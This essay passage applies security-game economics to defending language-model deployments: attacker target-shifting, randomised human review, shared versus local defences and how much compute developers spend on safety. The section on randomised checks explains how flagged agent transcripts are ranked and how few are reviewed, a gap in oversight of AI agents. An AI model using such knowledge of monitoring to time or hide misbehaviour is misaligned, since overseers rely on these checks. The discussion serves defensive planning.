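In *Choosing What to Protect*, Bier (2005) models this problem as a game. A defender divides effort among several targets, and an attacker sees the result and chooses the target with the highest expected value to the attacker. The defender doesn't know exactly what the attacker values. Bier shows that a target can be "too secure", because protecting it can send attackers to something more valuable. The defender may do better by protecting the first target less, even if protection is free. It can also be best to leave a low-value target unprotected.

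Bier was writing about terrorism, and the attacker in the game can hit only one target. People who attack language models can often hit many at once, for example by sending the same malicious email to a thousand assistants. That should make shifting between targets less of a problem, but doesn't eliminate it. *Multi-dimensional Network Security Game* (2022) models an attacker who can spread effort over many targets, and this attacker may still look for new targets when the defender has plenty of resources.

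Other attackers hardly adapt. The scripts that contact every open model server probably aren't tailored to each owner's defences. *Hybrid defensive resource allocations in the face of partially strategic attackers* (Shan and Zhuang, 2013) models a defender whose attackers are only partly strategic, which seems closer to the mixture that AI companies face. A team could use the simple marginal rule for the scripts and assume that people who choose their targets will shift somewhat in response to defences.

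Attackers may also give up if good defences make attacks unprofitable. If a success earns an attacker $20,000 and an attempt costs $5, the company has to push the success rate below 0.025 percent. If each attempt required a new verified account that cost $100, a rate below 0.5 percent would be enough. Bier recommends raising attackers' costs when there are too many targets to protect one by one, as with shop chatbots.

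This possibility can justify much more spending than Gordon and Loeb's ceiling allows. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) adds a rational attacker to the problem and finds that the Gordon-Loeb model often recommends spending too little. In some cases the defender should spend up to the full potential loss. A small difference in the system's initial vulnerability can also change the best decision from spending heavily to spending nothing.

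(Some hackers prefer well-defended systems because they enjoy the challenge. Bier's game leaves them out, and a company that advertises an unbreakable model may attract them.)

### Randomised checks

In Bier's game, the defender usually does better by announcing the defences, because attackers then avoid the best-protected targets or give up. The defender also doesn't need to randomise, as long as it can divide effort finely. Air marshals are an exception, because a marshal can't be split between flights. If attackers knew which flights had marshals, they would choose the others.

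Human investigators have the same limitation. Suppose a company's only investigator can watch just one of two agents each day and stops 80 percent of the thefts from that agent. A theft from agent A is worth $10,000, and one from agent B $20,000. The table shows what an attacker can expect to gain from a theft that would succeed if nobody were watching.

| Investigator's schedule | Gain from attacking A | Gain from attacking B |
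|---|---|---|
| Always watch B | $10,000 | $4,000 |
| Choose by coin toss | $6,000 | $12,000 |
| Watch B three days in four, at random | $8,000 | $8,000 |

If the investigator always watches B, the attackers go to A. If a coin toss decides which agent to watch, B is still too attractive a target. Watching B on three days in four, chosen at random, limits the attackers to $8,000 whatever they do, and the company can't do better with one investigator. The company can publish these odds, as long as nobody outside can tell which agent the investigator is watching that day.

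Economists call this a *Stackelberg* game, in which one side commits to a plan and the other responds to it. Researchers have applied such games widely in security. Qian, Haskell and Tambe point out in *Robust Strategy against Unknown Risk-averse Attackers in Security Games* that some attackers dislike risk. A thief who could lose an expensive stolen account might stay away even if the chance of meeting the investigator were fairly small.

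Filters can check everything, so randomising matters most for human review. When Anthropic monitors its own agents, the system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and people review only the 50 or so with the highest priority, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report. If five of those 50 places went to flagged transcripts chosen at random, each flagged transcript would have about a 1 in 20,000 chance of being chosen this way. Those odds wouldn't deter anyone, but over a year people would read 260 randomly chosen transcripts and might find a type of misbehaviour that the system ranks too low.

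### Shared and local defences

Some defences, such as a spending limit on a shopping agent, protect only one deployment. Others protect every deployment of a language model, but Gordon and Loeb say that their economic model doesn't cover cases where one investment protects several things with related risks.

To value a shared defence, a developer has to add up its benefits across all deployments. Suppose 1,000 businesses use the same model for payment agents, and each expects to lose $400,000 a year to attacks. Extra training costs $1 million and lowers the attackers' success rate from 2 to 1.8 percent. The training saves each business $40,000 a year, so no single business would pay for it, but the total saving is $40 million a year.

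Now suppose every business requires a person to approve payments above $500. The expected loss at each falls to $10,000. The same training would save only $1,000 per business, or $1 million in total, and would barely cover its cost. A developer needs to know how many of its customers have set limits to estimate what further training is worth. It shouldn't assume that all of them have, given how few owners of open model servers install updates.

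Local limits help much less when the user is the attacker. Someone who uses a coding agent to break into a hospital won't limit what the agent may do, so the hospital has to rely on its own security and on the protections the developer applies to all users. But an attack that gets past a model's training may work on every product that uses the model, unless the operators have added protections of their own.

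The cost of a defence usually falls on whoever controls that part of the system:

| Defence | What it protects | Who usually pays |
|---|---|---|
| Training the model to refuse or to resist injection | Every deployment of that model | Developer |
| Filters and monitoring on the developer's servers | All the traffic they cover | Developer, perhaps passed on in prices |
| Logins, permissions and spending limits | One deployment | Operator |
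| Approving an agent's actions | One user's accounts | User, in time and attention |
| Fixing a flaw in a gateway | Everyone who installs the update | The software's maintainers, then each operator |

*OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI won't bill customers for the monitoring system it introduced after the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI could still recover the cost later through its general prices.

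Safety research can also reduce the service customers get. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a developer that divides its computing power among customers, safety research and research on new capabilities. Extra safety research can take computing power from either of the other two. Taking it from capability research delays new capabilities, which gives safety researchers more time but makes customers wait longer for better models. Taking it from customers avoids that delay. Which option sacrifices less depends on how much customers would gain after the current period of rapid development.

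In Gan's main scenario, moving computing power from customers to safety research early on lowers the probability of a catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent if the risk is smaller to begin with. These results depend on assumptions about how well safety research works, so a developer can't use them to predict what its next dollar will achieve. But they suggest that the timing of safety spending matters, as well as the amount.

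### Losses that fall on other people

The party that pays for a defence often isn't the one that benefits. Suppose misuse of the restricted frontier model would cause $1 billion of harm but cost its developer only $50 million in lawsuits and lost business. At the original 0.1 percent success rate, the developer's own expected loss is $500,000 a year, so a 1 percent cut saves it $5,000. A developer that counted only its own losses wouldn't spend $50,000 on that cut, although the cut would save $100,000 in total. *Investing in Cybersecurity* describes an extension of the Gordon–Loeb model that adds the losses of other organizations and individuals to the firm's own. Legal liability has a similar effect if courts make developers pay for a larger share of the harm.

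Separate owners can also spend too much. In Bier's game, each owner has a reason to be slightly harder to attack than the neighbours, who respond in the same way. The result is a "security race" in which some of the money only moves attackers around. A single defender responsible for all the targets would spend less and lose less overall. Bier notes that the opposite can happen with computer viruses, where one owner's protection also protects the neighbours, so they may spend too little.

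Both problems could arise with language models. A filter that makes one company's email assistant harder to hijack may send attackers to another company's, while repairing a gateway that leaks keys protects the third parties criminals would use those keys against. A developer that serves both companies can consider both effects. It has less reason to care when its safeguards send an attacker to a competitor's model, as happened when Anthropic banned the virologists' platform.

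### What developers publish about their spending

No developer seems to have published how it divides safety spending among its deployments. The closest figure comes from Anthropic, whose *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) includes computing power use as one of three measures. Safety work took about 6 percent of the computing power the company used for AI research and development between July 13 and 20, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

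The 6 percent figure covers a single week and may understate the company's effort. According to IT之家, Anthropic says that safety research usually needs much less computing power than training a frontier model, so the share doesn't measure the total investment in safety. For example, an investigator who bans criminals' accounts may use hardly any computing power.

The figure is also hard to convert into money. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. That total includes the cost of serving customers, while the 6 percent applies only to research and development. If the July week was typical and costs were proportional to computing power, safety research used less than $600 million of computing in the quarter. The exact amount depends on how Anthropic divides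 its computing power between research and customers.

*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) measures the share of companies' publications that concern safety. Outsiders can count publications easily, but the count leaves out much of the work that protects particular deployments, such as running filters, vetting customers and fixing permissions.

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that every company log the type of computing work it does, the model involved and the chip hours used. Such a log could show how much monitoring each model receives. But they designed it mainly to verify a slowdown in AI development, and the public summary would separate capability research from other uses without distinguishing between deployments.

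To check whether a developer follows the marginal rule, outsiders would need to know how much it spends on each deployment, including staff, and how much loss it estimates the latest addition to that spending prevented. Even without giving dollar figures, a developer could publish which safeguards it added most recently, which deployments they protect, and which safeguards were next in line but not funded.
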